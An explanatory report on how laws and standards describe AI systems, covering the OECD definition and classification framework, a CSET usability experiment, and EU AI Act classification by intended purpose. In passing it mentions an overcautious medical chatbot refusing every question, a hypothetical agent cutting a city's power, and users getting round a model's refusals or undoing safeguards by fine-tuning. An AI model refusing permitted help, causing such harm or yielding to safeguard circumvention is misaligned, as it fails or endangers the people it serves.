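# Describing AI Systems for Governance: Capability, Behaviour and Deployment Context

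## What a governance description of an AI system must settle

A governance description of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is the passage in a law, treaty, standard or contract that specifies which systems the rule covers. Lawyers call this coverage the rule's material scope. Some descriptions list technical features, such as whether a program learns from data. Others are based on what a system can do, how it has behaved, or where and why people use it. The choice matters because a rule can cover a system under one description but not another.

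If a health ministry orders hospitals to test "AI tools" before using them, someone must decide whether a script that flags overdue appointments is an AI tool, whether the hospital or the vendor has to run the test, what result would count as proof, and whether last year's result still holds after an update. Organisations struggle even with the first question. *The Switch, the Ladder, and the Matrix* (Mökander, Sheth and colleagues, 2023), which draws on interviews with managers and software developers, reports that many organisations cannot list the AI systems they build or use because they have no procedure for deciding what belongs on the list.

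### The OECD definition

Most official definitions of AI are based on one written by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. Its members adopted the definition in May 2019 and revised it in November 2023. The OECD gave its reasons for each revision and later published an explanatory memorandum (OECD, 2024). The OECD's *What is AI?* explains that members defined an "AI system" rather than "AI" because a system is more concrete and easier for policymakers to work with.

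| Element | Meaning | Change in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-based system | The thing defined is a machine, not a field of research | None |
| Objectives | A developer may program the goal directly, or the goal may lie implicit in rules or training data | The 2019 text covered only human-defined objectives |
| Inference from input | The system takes in data, rules or a prompt and works out how to produce an output | New, to stress the role of input |
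| Outputs | Predictions, content, recommendations or decisions | Members added "content" to make clear that generative AI counts |
| Environment | The outputs can influence physical or virtual surroundings | "Physical" replaced "real", since virtual environments are real too |
| Autonomy | Systems differ in how far they can learn or act without people | New wording compares different systems, not one system over time |
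| Adaptiveness | Some systems go on changing after deployment | New |

ChatGPT shows why the members rewrote the element on objectives. It acquired its goals partly by imitating human text and partly through training on people's ratings of its answers; nobody programmed them line by line.

The OECD's definition of AI is very broad, and the organisation concedes that no clear line separates AI from other software. Both a music recommender and a model that can break into a computer network meet it. The definition includes no measure of how capable a system is, how it tends to behave or how much harm its use could do, and it deliberately leaves out liability. The OECD expects governments to add their own criteria. Of the definition's elements, adaptiveness creates the most awkward problem for governments. If a system keeps learning after release, a safety assurance given at release may no longer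 hold, and a regulator would need assurances about every future version.

### Where the model ends and the system begins

A language model is a large set of numbers, called weights, together with a specification for computing with them. A chatbot is a system that combines a model with an interface, standing instructions, filters and perhaps tools. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 gives model providers and system providers different duties, so companies have to be able to distinguish the model from the system.

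Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, searched existing texts for the boundary between a model and a system. They screened 896 academic records, kept 37 studies, and read more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents by hand. They found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms, and 43 of "AI model". Most of the official definitions trace back through the OECD to a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in which a "model" is an agent's picture of how the world works, such as that food decays in a closed fridge or that a given action will have a given effect. The agent uses this picture to decide what to do. A modern language model makes the decision itself, and it is not obvious what it is a model *of*. The OECD broadened the term to cover such models, and Sun and colleagues find five different senses of it in the 2024 memorandum.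 This ambiguity does less harm in a non-binding text than in the AI Act, which adopted much of the OECD's wording and attaches legal duties to it.

Their own proposal is narrow, and they limit it to today's neural networks. A model consists of trained parameters and the architecture needed to run them. A system consists of one or more models, an interface that exchanges inputs and outputs with an environment, and the configuration that joins the parts. A part belongs to the model if it is a component of the system and is made of trained parameters. The weights meet both conditions, as does an adapter, a small set of extra trained weights that a developer attaches to a frozen model. A system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) does not meet both, and neither does a database that the model looks things up in or the temperature setting, which affects how the system picks its next word.

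Filters are hard to classify as part of the model or part of the system. Sun and colleagues allow at one point that a trained filter could be part of the model, but elsewhere they treat filters as parts of the system. Their rule for grouping components suggests an answer. Under that rule, trained parts form one model when they work together on a single inference and are no use separately. A filter that can run alone would then be a second model inside the same system.

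A criminal case in Shanghai depended on the distinction between a model and the system built around it. In September 2025 a court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a companion app built on another company's language model, of producing obscene materials for profit. The developers argued that the model could already write sexual content and that their app merely exposed this ability. The court held them responsible for what they had added, including rewritten system prompts and the way they had configured the safety constraints. Sun and colleagues write that their definitions would lead to the same conclusion, since the developers had changed the system around the model and not the model itself. In the United States, a settlement with the facial recognition company Clearview AI restricted access to its database of faces but let it keep selling its algorithm. The definitions leave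 open whether the stored face data count as biometric data, which is a separate legal question. In both cases, the definitions help identify which part of the product a court or regulator has acted against, and therefore who is able to comply.

They leave open how much a developer must change the weights before the result is a new model with a new responsible provider. European Commission guidance uses a third of the original training compute as a marker, but a small amount of cheap fine-tuning can undo a model's safeguards. They also don't settle whether an agent's tools are part of the system, a question that is becoming more important. *Mind the Gap* (2026) attributes the autonomy of AI agents to system prompts, access permissions, sandboxing and the code that runs the model in a loop, all of which are outside the weights. It argues that legal definitions routinely fail to distinguish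 these components from the model's capability.

### Capability, behaviour and deployment context

Capability, behaviour and deployment context each require a different kind of evidence. *Capability* is what a competent user can get a model or system to do. *Behaviour* is what the model or system does, and how often, under stated conditions; researchers call a tendency to behave in some way a *propensity*. *Deployment context* covers who uses a system, for what task, in what setting, with what access and under what supervision.

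Evidence of capability comes from tests in which the testers try hard to draw it out. A failed test may only mean that they wrote a poor prompt or withheld a useful tool, so their effort, known as elicitation, is part of the result. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is a voluntary set of commitments through which developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models can comply with the AI Act. It requires signatories to report how they elicited the model and to compare the risks with safeguards in place against the risks with the model fully elicited.

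There is some disagreement about how reliably a model must perform a task for it to count as a capability. *CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2027) counts only what a model can "reliably perform" under specified conditions. That definition suits a hospital choosing software better than a regulator worried about weapons, since one success in fifty attempts may be enough for an attacker.

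Behaviour calls for observed rates, and it has a different mathematical shape. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, start from a standard formula for capability tests, in which the chance of success on a task is

P = σ(a(θ − b)).

Here θ is the system's ability, b the difficulty of the task, a the sharpness with which success rises, and σ an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. For a propensity they multiply two such curves,

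P = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)),

where A rescales the peak to 1. Success is now likely only while the tendency θ stays between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. If u goes to infinity, so that too much is never a problem, the formula turns back into the one for capability.

One test item offers a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. On average these pay $10, $15 and $5. An overly cautious system takes the first and a reckless one takes the last. Both earn less on average than they would with the second option, even though they can do the arithmetic.

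The team pushed six families of language models in both directions on four propensities: preferring red to blue, risk aversion, extraversion, and answering beyond their knowledge. They kept the questions easy so that a lack of skill would not explain failures. Propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on new tasks, and propensity and capability together predicted it better than either alone. This is good evidence that the two are distinct and measurable, but weaker evidence about the tendencies lawmakers worry about, such as deceiving a supervisor, which are very different from a preference for red. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) proposes a broader, generic set of propensities so that researchers need not build new ones for each problem. The formula is still useful for drafting standards. A capability threshold can be a single number, but a behavioural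 standard often needs two limits, because a medical chatbot can fail its patients by refusing every question as well as by answering too readily.

Evidence about deployment context has to come from facts about how a system is used, which benchmarks don't provide. Schwartz and colleagues use the example of a classroom chatbot. Teachers, school leaders and families first say what worries them, for instance that pupils and staff will let the chatbot make their judgments for them. Evaluators turn that worry into something observable, such as how often people stop reviewing the content they receive, then test it with real users and keep monitoring after launch. This takes a lot of resources, and Schwartz and colleagues admit that it may be beyond many individual teams.

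A system's capability, behaviour and deployment context can vary separately. A model able to write working attack code may refuse nearly every request for it, so its capability is high but its observed harm is low until somebody finds a way round the refusals. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues describe a scheduling system that can find the best allocation of staff but favours one gender when it assigns responsibilities. A crude program that puts emergency patients in the wrong order can cause deaths, even though it would fail every test designed for advanced models. Mökander and colleagues point out that a hospital's administrative time-tracking system need not be critical just because the hospital is. The three are not fully independent, however. Capability limits what a system can do, and AlienChat's system prompts changed behaviour while the weights stayed the same.

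### The Switch, the Ladder and the Matrix

Once the drafters of a rule know which facts matter to them, they still have to turn those facts into categories. Mökander and colleagues reviewed earlier attempts to do this and found three patterns. They judged each pattern by whether it covers the right systems, whether non-experts can apply it with little effort, and whether it will still work as technology changes.

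The *Switch* classifies each system as either in scope or out of scope. One example is a 2020 definition from the engineering association IEEE, which is based on autonomy and the ability to adapt, and so excludes a fixed expert system that only organises information for a human decision-maker. A Switch is easy to remember and apply. But it draws one line across a continuum, so it tends to include too many systems or too few, and it becomes outdated if it names a particular technique.

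The *Ladder* sorts uses by risk. Germany's Data Ethics Commission proposed five rungs in 2018, from no special measures for harmless applications to a partial or complete ban for intolerable ones. Because the rungs are defined by harm rather than technology, the scheme stays usable as technology changes, and it fits the risk management that large organisations already do. But somebody has to estimate the likelihood and severity of harm in advance, often without usable probabilities. That person may also have a stake in the result, such as a manager who wants a project to survive and so has a reason to place it on a low rung.

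The *Matrix* scores a system on several dimensions at once, such as its context, data and technical design. The best-known example is the OECD's 2022 classification framework, which has five dimensions. A Matrix describes a system most fully and can help identify specific precautions. It also takes the most work, its dimensions affect one another, and its categories go out of date as the technology changes.

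The 2021 draft of the AI Act combined two of the patterns, using a Switch to decide what counted as AI and then a Ladder to decide which systems deserved closer oversight. Mökander and colleagues wrote mainly for organisations putting their own ethics principles into practice, which can tolerate some vagueness. They acknowledge that courts cannot, but this problem counts against the Matrix as a legal test more heavily than their comparison suggests.

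### One model under three descriptions

Suppose a developer releases a language model in the European Union whose capabilities match those of the most advanced models. The AI Act classes it as a general-purpose model with systemic risk, and high training compute creates a presumption that a model belongs in this class. The developer then has extra duties, which the European Commission says apply to a small number of providers. If the developer has signed the Code of Practice, it must assess at least four risks, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; offensive cyber operations; and harmful manipulation. It must also give the EU's AI Office a report on the model by the time of release, or an interim report if the office accepts a short delay. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models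 began on August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

Some months later the model, running as an agent for an electricity company, cuts off power to a city. This behaviour triggers a new duty, even though the model's capabilities have not changed and testing them again would reveal nothing new. The developer must report the harm, the chain of events and outputs that led to it, and the root cause. If the incident undermines the developer's case that the model's risks are acceptable, the developer must also revise its original report.

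Two software firms build the same model, with identical weights, into products for the same hospital. One product ranks patients arriving at the emergency department. The EU AI Act lists this use as high-risk, so the firm that sells the product takes on the duties of a high-risk system's provider. The other product drafts letters confirming appointments, and its seller has none of those duties.

The hospital's purchase can also affect the developer's reporting. Under the Code, a change in how customers use a model or build it into systems can be grounds for updating the report, as can new tools or further training. Even without such changes, a developer must send an update on its most capable models at least every six months, unless one of a few exceptions applies, such as no change in capabilities, propensities or affordances (the tools and permissions that let a model act). But a developer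 that sells access over the internet may not know that one of its thousands of customers is using the model to rank emergency patients.

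## The OECD classification framework and a test of whether people can use it

In February 2022 the OECD (2022) published its Matrix, the Framework for the Classification of AI Systems. It is a questionnaire for classifying any system that meets the OECD's definition of an AI system. More than 60 experts contributed, under three co-chairs: Marko Grobelnik of Slovenia's Jožef Stefan Institute, Dewey Murdick of CSET and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic. They settled on 37 criteria, grouped into five "dimensions".

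| Dimension | Criteria | Typical questions |
|---|---|---|
| People & Planet | 6 | How well trained are the users? Can people opt out of the output or challenge it? Could it affect their rights? |
| Economic Context | 6 | Which industry uses the system? Would a breakdown disrupt essential services? How widely is it deployed? |
| Data & Input | 9 | Do people or sensors collect the data? Can the data identify someone? |
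| AI Model | 11 | Does the model follow human-written rules, learn from data, or both? Does it keep changing in use? |
| Task & Output | 5 | What does the system do (recognise, forecast, personalise)? How far can it act without a person? |

The framework is mainly meant to describe a system as it is used in a particular project. The last three dimensions can also describe a system still in development, which the OECD calls AI "in the lab". The first two apply only once the system is "in the field", with users and an industry around it. The OECD advises answering 13 of the 37 criteria, such as data quality and technical maturity, only where objective and consistent information exists.

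### Face recognition in two settings

The classification here is an illustration that applies the answer options in the OECD's report to a border gate, an example the report does not work through. Suppose an airport installs gates that photograph each arriving passenger and compare the picture with the passport photo. The gate opens if the two match; otherwise it stays shut and a border officer takes over. Every passenger has to use a gate. A hotel chain buys the same product for check-in, where a match releases a room key and a mismatch sends the guest to reception. Guests can also skip the camera and go straight to reception.

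| Criterion | Border gate | Hotel check-in |
|---|---|---|
| Users' competency | Trained practitioners (officers) | Amateurs (untrained reception staff) |
| Affected groups | Travellers, including children and other vulnerable people; a government agency | Consumers, workers, a business |
| Optionality and redress | Cannot opt out; can challenge a rejection | Can opt out; can challenge a rejection |
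| Human rights at stake | Liberty, privacy, equal treatment | Privacy, equal treatment |
| Well-being | Social connections, job quality | Job quality |
| Potential to displace workers | High | High |
| Industry | Public administration and defence | Accommodation and food service |
| Business function | Compliance and justice | Customer service |
| Business model | Public service | For profit |
| Critical function | Yes | No |
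| Breadth of deployment | Narrow | Narrow |
| Technical maturity | Highest of nine levels | Highest of nine levels |

Nine of these twelve answers change with the setting. The 25 answers in the other three dimensions stay the same:

- **Data & Input.** A camera collects the live picture and the person provides the passport photo. One is real-time data and the other static. Both are personal data that identify someone, and both arrive as images with structured details attached, in a standard format and in small volumes. Assume that their quality is good enough for the task.
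- **AI Model.** The product contains one proprietary neural network, which learned from labelled faces on the vendor's own servers and stopped learning before release. It tells faces apart and does not generate new ones. The same input always gives the same result, and every customer gets the same version. The vendor publishes some information about the model but does not explain individual decisions.
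- **Task & Output.** The system performs recognition and combines it with an action, the opening of a gate or the release of a key. It belongs to computer vision, and methods for testing it exist.

The last question, autonomy, is the hardest to answer. The OECD's scale has four levels: a system with no autonomy only advises, one with low autonomy acts if a person agrees, one with medium autonomy acts unless a person vetoes, and one with high autonomy acts without human involvement. The gate has high autonomy when it opens, since no officer approved the match, but when it stays shut, an officer makes the decision. Whoever fills in the form has to choose one level for both cases. The OECD had similar trouble with its own example of a credit-scoring system, which it rates as low autonomy in its report but medium in the slides for the launch event, OECD's *Enabling effective AI policies* (2022).

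The example also shows how little the framework records about capability and behaviour. It records what task a system performs but not how well, and its criterion on evaluation covers whether test methods exist, not the test results. Two gates could get identical answers on all 37 criteria even if one wrongly rejects one traveller in a thousand and the other wrongly rejects one in ten. The OECD left safeguards and other mitigation measures for later work, and excluded military systems.

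General-purpose models fit the framework badly because most of the answers depend on a use that hasn't been decided yet. The OECD classified GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as a creative-writing application. On that basis, it performs no critical function and people can opt out of it. A product that used GPT-3 to give medical advice would need different answers. Nearly all the responses for GPT-3 depend on the application, according to the launch slides. Murdick made the same point about face recognition at the launch. According to the OECD's *What do AI systems and cows have in common?*, he considered classifying a general face recognition capability much less useful than classifying a system with a described deployment.

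### The CSET experiment

A classification framework is of little use to a regulator if two officials who read the same file classify the system differently. *Classifying AI Systems* (Aiken, 2021) reports an experiment in which CSET tested an early version of the OECD framework against three simpler ones. The test was not fully independent, because Catherine Aiken, who works at CSET, also drafted parts of the OECD's report.

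CSET recruited 361 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks. Only 13% said they were highly familiar with AI. Each person used one framework to classify three to five systems from short written descriptions, and together they produced 1,831 classifications. The systems included a missile defence system, a credit scorer, a tool that predicts harmful drug interactions, and AlphaGo Zero, which plays the board game Go.

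Three of the frameworks, which CSET developed in discussions with the US Department of Homeland Security, had only two dimensions, autonomy and impact. They differed mainly in how they named the levels of autonomy:

- high, medium, low and none;
- significant, some and minimal;
- action, decision and perception. A system with action autonomy carries out the action itself, one with decision autonomy makes a recommendation that a person must carry out, and one with perception autonomy only flags information.

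The fourth framework used nine criteria from the OECD's draft.

Aiken scored each criterion separately for each system, for instance the autonomy of AlphaGo Zero. She called a classification consistent if at least 65% of respondents gave the same answer, and accurate if at least 65% gave the experts' answer. Usually three to five experts from CSET and the OECD's group classified each system. Because they sometimes disagreed and CSET merged their answers into one, Aiken treats accuracy as the weaker measure.

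Respondents who used the OECD criteria were consistent on 51% of the 63 combinations of system and criterion, and accurate on 48%. The results varied widely by criterion.

| OECD criterion | Systems classified accurately, out of 7 |
|---|---|
| Task (at least one named correctly) | 6 |
| Critical function | 5 |
| Type of user | 5 |
| Industry | 4 |
| Impact on people | 4 |
| Who or what collects the data | 3 |
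| Structure of the data | 2 |
| How the model acquired its abilities | 1 |
| Autonomy | 0 |

People judged the setting fairly well and the technical characteristics badly, except for the system's task, where they could tick several answers. They were consistent about the autonomy of only one system, the drug interaction tool, which 76% rated medium and the experts rated low. The two-dimension frameworks had the same weakness. Aiken also calculated how often any two respondents agreed. Agreement reached 94% on the impact of the missile defence system but was 28% on the autonomy of two other systems, using the scale from high to none. Picking at random among its four levels would produce 25% agreement.

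The framework that used the labels action, decision and perception performed best of the three simple ones. Its users matched the experts on 73% of impact answers and 48% of autonomy answers. Aiken concludes that descriptive labels work better than high, medium and low. This is plausible, since readers can infer more about what to look for from "action" than from "high", but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. The framework that used high, medium and low also had longer definitions and an extra level, and CSET tested it three months earlier on a different group. A fairer comparison is with the framework that used significant, some and minimal, because its definitions were similarly short. The two differed only slightly in how consistently people judged autonomy. Even with the best-performing framework, respondents agreed about the autonomy of only two systems out of eight.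 CSET had firmer evidence for a simpler aid, a grid summarising the levels. In the group where only some people received the grid, those without it matched the experts on 43% of answers, significantly less often than those who had it.

Answers also varied more when a description gave no specific use. One system scored the quality of face photographs for developers of face recognition. Its description did not name an industry, and respondents assigned it to several, from information and communication to public administration. About 64% thought it put fundamental rights at risk, although it only rated photographs. Aiken suspects that public debate about face recognition influenced them. If so, people can rely on a system's reputation when its description is vague, which is a good reason for a registry to require the use case.

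Officials and specialists also had trouble, which suggests that the respondents' lack of expertise was not the only problem. Eleven US government staff took the same test with the simple frameworks. They matched the experts on 58% of answers, against 52% for the online workers, and were consistent on only 29% of autonomy classifications, though eleven people are too few to conclude much from. The OECD ran a larger survey in June 2021, open to people from government, business, civil society and universities, and received 151 complete classifications of seven systems. Average agreement was 85% on whether personal data could identify someone, 70% on critical functions and 56% on autonomy. The OECD responded to low agreement by marking some criteria to be answered only where good information exists. It marked data quality, which had 52% agreement, but not autonomy.

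The full framework is probably harder to use than these results suggest. CSET explained in a January 2021 memo to the OECD (2021) that it had left several technical criteria out of the test, including the origin of the data and the type of model, because they required too much jargon or information that descriptions rarely contain. Even the shortened version deterred people. Of those who read a framework's instructions and then classified nothing, 76% had received the OECD framework.

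CSET collected its data almost two years before the release of ChatGPT, and each of its test systems did one kind of job, so the experiment doesn't show how people would classify a chatbot that writes poems for one user and reviews contracts for another. Respondents also worked from a paragraph of text, whereas an inspector could question the vendor or watch the system run. More importantly, agreement between readers doesn't show that a classification is useful. Everyone might agree that a system has high impact and low autonomy, but those labels might not help predict whether it will hurt anyone. CSET did begin classifying systems from a public database of AI incidents, and had covered more than 100 by late 2021, but all of those systems had already gone wrong. To find out whether the categories predict harm, researchers would also need to classify comparable systems that had not gone wrong.

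### Official use since 2022

Britain's medicines regulator and the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the National Health Service on which treatments and devices to adopt, were early users of the framework and adapted it to sort AI products for assessment. According to the OECD's launch slides, researchers compared 21 candidate frameworks for this purpose and ranked the OECD's as the most complete. The CSET results suggest that the framework suits this kind of use, where the field is narrow, the assessors are trained and the deployment is known.

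The OECD has also reused the framework for reporting incidents. OECD staff drew on it and three other resources to identify 88 possible criteria for describing a system or an incident. The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, published in 2025, narrows these to 29. If governments collect reports in this form and also keep registers of systems described in similar terms, they could make the comparison that CSET's incident data did not allow.

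The questionnaire has changed less. The incident report's acknowledgements refer to the OECD's "former" expert group on classification, and in August 2026 the OECD's website still presented the 2022 framework. The OECD has since turned to AI agents, and *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026) compares existing definitions of agents and relates their common features to the OECD definition of an AI system. Agents make the autonomy question even harder to answer, because users can change how much autonomy an agent has. A programmer may require a coding agent to ask for approval before every command in the morning and let it run unattended in the afternoon, which would move it from low autonomy to high.

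## The EU AI Act: regulating by intended purpose

The European Union's AI Act classifies AI systems mainly by *intended purpose*, the use its provider specifies for a system, so it mostly avoids the question about autonomy that gave users of the OECD framework so much trouble. A tool that ranks job applicants is high-risk whether it rejects people by itself or only advises a recruiter. General-purpose models are the main exception. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a summary its research service updated in October 2026, the Act regulates systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities.

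To find out what the Act requires, a company must determine whether its product is an AI system, whether the Act bans the practice, whether the use is high-risk, and who counts as the provider. Most duties depend on whether the use is high-risk.

### What counts as an AI system

The definition in Article 3(1) follows the OECD's almost word for word, including the element of inference from input. The Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. The Commission's guidelines on the definition, published in February 2025, treat the capacity to infer as the main difference between AI and other software. They exclude four kinds of program:

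- basic data processing, such as a spreadsheet or a database query that lists last month's customers;
- classical heuristics, such as a chess program that searches through possible moves and scores each position with a fixed formula;
- simple prediction, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average;
- methods that speed up established mathematical optimisation, such as a model that approximates part of a physics simulation so that a weather forecast finishes sooner.

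The exclusion for optimisation is awkward because the guidelines give logistic regression as an example of an established method, and banks have long used it to score borrowers, a use the Act lists as high-risk. The line between rules and inference can also produce odd results. A hand-written script that rejects every applicant without a degree is probably not an AI system, so the Act doesn't apply to it, even if it rejects more people than a language model would.

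### What the Act bans

The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine prohibited practices, including social scoring, harmful manipulation, and scraping the internet indiscriminately to build face recognition databases. The newest ban took effect on December 2, 2026. It covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

Several of the bans depend on the setting. Emotion recognition is illegal in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere it is legal but usually classified as high-risk. The type of data also matters, because the Act defines emotion recognition as inference from biometric data. This definition covers software that infers an employee's mood from facial expressions or typing rhythm, but not from the wording of an email.

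### Which uses are high-risk

A system can be high-risk in two ways. The first is that it is a product covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and those laws require an outside body to assess the product. AI used in robot-assisted surgery is an example.

The other way a system becomes high-risk is through Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and elections. The provider must intend the system for one of the specific uses listed, not just for work in one of these areas. The Commission can change the list only under conditions set by the Act.

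The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, explain how the Commission interprets these rules. Their examples show how much the Act's approach differs from the OECD's. The airport gate and the hotel check-in, which differed so much under the OECD framework, fall into the same class under the draft. Both compare one face with one passport. The Act calls this biometric verification and leaves it out of the high-risk category for biometrics. But if the airport also checked each traveller's face against a database of wanted criminals, the gate would become a remote biometric identification system, which is high-risk.

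Some listed uses can escape the high-risk class through an exception in Article 6(3), which the Commission calls the filter. The provider must show that the system meets at least one of four conditions:

1. It performs a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicate documents.
2. It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, for example by polishing the text.
3. It detects patterns in past human decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing those decisions unless a person properly reviews them.
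4. It prepares for an assessment, for instance by indexing files, without evaluating the case.

The filter is never available to a system that profiles people, meaning that it automatically processes personal data to evaluate characteristics such as their performance at work. Human review alone is not enough to qualify a system for the filter. Providers assess for themselves whether their systems qualify, but they must document their reasoning and register the system in an EU database. National authorities can check the assessment and fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns businesses that the filter may be narrower than many expect.

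The draft's examples from recruitment make the boundaries clearer. Suppose that a vendor uses one language model to build seven separate products.

| Product | Class under the draft | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks applicants and names a "top 5" | High-risk | Recruiters can override the ranking, but rely on it heavily |
| Decides which qualifications a job requires, then writes the job description | High-risk | It affects who can get the job |
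| Writes a job description from qualifications that a recruiter chose | Exempt | Narrow procedural task |
| Schedules interviews | Exempt | Purely logistical |
| Checks whether an applicant belongs to the bar association | Exempt | It only confirms a fact |
| Flags discriminatory wording in job adverts | Not a listed use | It neither recruits nor selects anyone |
| Helps an applicant adapt a CV to a vacancy | Not a listed use | The applicant controls it |

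Since the model is the same in every row, the draft separates the products by their influence on who gets the job.

### How a purpose becomes official

Article 3(12) defines an AI system's intended purpose as the use the provider states in its instructions for use, marketing, public statements and technical documentation, including the context and conditions of use they specify. An official can therefore compare a company's claim about its product with the company's own advertisements. The company must do the assessment before it puts the product on the market, so the product can be high-risk before anyone has used it.

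*Reasonably foreseeable misuse* is use outside the intended purpose that could result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. For example, recruiters might type "best candidate" into a searchable CV database, which is exempt, and treat the order of the results as a ranking. Such misuse does not by itself make a system high-risk, but the provider of a system that is already high-risk has to take it into account when managing risks.

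This distinction is hard to apply to a chatbot sold for almost any task. The European Commission proposes in the general part of its draft that if a provider presents a system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the intended purpose includes those uses and the system is high-risk. This applies especially where the uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do, the Commission adds. A disclaimer in the terms of service does not exclude a use that the advertising promotes.

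DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, reads this as a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk, and warns that providers may find it hard to rebut. Many providers advertise their products for recruitment, legal research or public-sector decisions. The Commission's position is sensible where a company promotes a use in its sales material and forbids it in the small print. It is harder to justify where the company never mentioned the use, because the Act defines intended purpose by what the provider specified, while the draft would let an authority infer a purpose from the system's capabilities when the documents leave a gap. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the meaning of the Act.

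### A chatbot that ranks job applicants

Suppose an employer receives 400 applications for one job, uploads the CVs to a general chatbot and asks for the best 20. The chatbot is an AI system, and ranking CVs is not a banned practice but is a listed use under employment. The filter doesn't apply because the chatbot evaluates each applicant's suitability from personal data, which is profiling. The remaining question is who must comply with the rules for high-risk systems.

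The Act gives most of the duties to the *provider*, who develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A *deployer* uses the system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional activity. If the vendor advertises the chatbot for "any office task" and shows a recruiter using it, the vendor is the provider of a high-risk system under the Commission's draft. The employer is a deployer and has a shorter list of duties, such as following the instructions and assigning competent people to oversee the system.

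If the vendor clearly excludes recruitment in all its documents and marketing, the chatbot is not high-risk when the vendor sells it. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, a deployer becomes a system's provider if it changes the intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. The employer would then have to meet the requirements for high-risk systems, including a conformity assessment, the formal procedure for showing that a system complies. A company can also become a provider by putting its own name on a high-risk system or by substantially modifying one.

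The original vendor normally has to help the new provider. In July 2026 lawmakers specified that the vendor must supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. But the vendor has none of these duties if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A vendor that excludes recruitment clearly enough to keep its chatbot out of the high-risk class has probably also met that condition. The employer would then have the provider's duties without the vendor's help. It could test for bias by submitting identical CVs under different names, but it could not document how the vendor trained the model.

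It is also unclear whether typing a prompt changes a system's intended purpose. The provider's documents define that purpose, and the employer has not rewritten them. The ranking could equally count as foreseeable misuse of a system that isn't high-risk. On that reading, neither the vendor nor the employer would have the duties for high-risk systems, even though 380 people had missed out on an interview. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, and this is probably the most important question to resolve in them.

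### What applies in December 2026

Most of this is not yet in force for the employer or the vendor. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI became law on July 27, 2026, six days before the high-risk rules were due to start applying. The European Parliament's summary gives the current timetable.

| Date | Rules that start to apply |
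|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | The first eight bans |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | Most of the remaining rules, with enforcement |
| December 2, 2026 | The new ban on sexual deepfakes and abuse material |
| December 2, 2027 | High-risk uses in Annex III |
| August 2, 2028 | High-risk AI in products under Annex I |

Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. In 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write standards for high-risk systems, since a provider that follows an official standard is presumed to comply. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 had published one standard, on quality management. The Commission had proposed to start the high-risk rules only after confirming that standards and other compliance tools were available. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has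 been published* reports that Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, rejected this and chose fixed dates.

The chatbot's vendor and the employer therefore have no high-risk duties under the Act until December 2027, although data protection and anti-discrimination law already apply to hiring. The high-risk rules cover tools that reach the market before then only if their design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline in 2030. A vendor that releases a ranking tool for private employers in mid-2027 and does not significantly change its design may never have to comply with the high-risk rules.

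The guidance is also unfinished. The European Commission published the classification guidelines as a draft on May 19, 2026 and took comments until July 23. Secure Privacy, a compliance software vendor, reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. The Commission has addressed agents in a short online FAQ answer, stating that an agent contains at least one general-purpose model and is an AI system because it will usually have an interface.

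### The military exclusion

The Act's exclusion for military systems also depends on purpose. The Act does not apply to AI systems when they are sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a soldier or a private contractor operates them. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that the July amendments left this exclusion unchanged. The Act also does not affect member states' powers over national security, and a separate EU law covers exports of dual-use goods.

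The word "exclusively" narrows the exclusion considerably. According to Recital 24, in the Act's preamble, a company that sells the same system to an army and a police force must comply with the Act from the start. The Act still does not apply to the army's use of the system for defence. The exclusion also mentions only AI systems, whereas the exclusion for scientific research mentions both systems and models. A developer of a general-purpose model therefore keeps its duties under the Act if an army is one of its many customers.

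If someone moves a military system to civilian use, even temporarily, the Act begins to apply. The recital makes whoever uses it for the new purpose responsible for compliance, unless the system already complies. Suppose an army has drones that recognise faces in live video. The Act doesn't apply while the army uses them for defence. If police borrow them to look for missing people in a city after a flood, they are carrying out real-time remote biometric identification in public. The Act bans this for law enforcement but makes an exception for finding missing people, so under the Commission's draft the system is high-risk. If the police use the drones to find shoplifters, no exception applies and the use is illegal.

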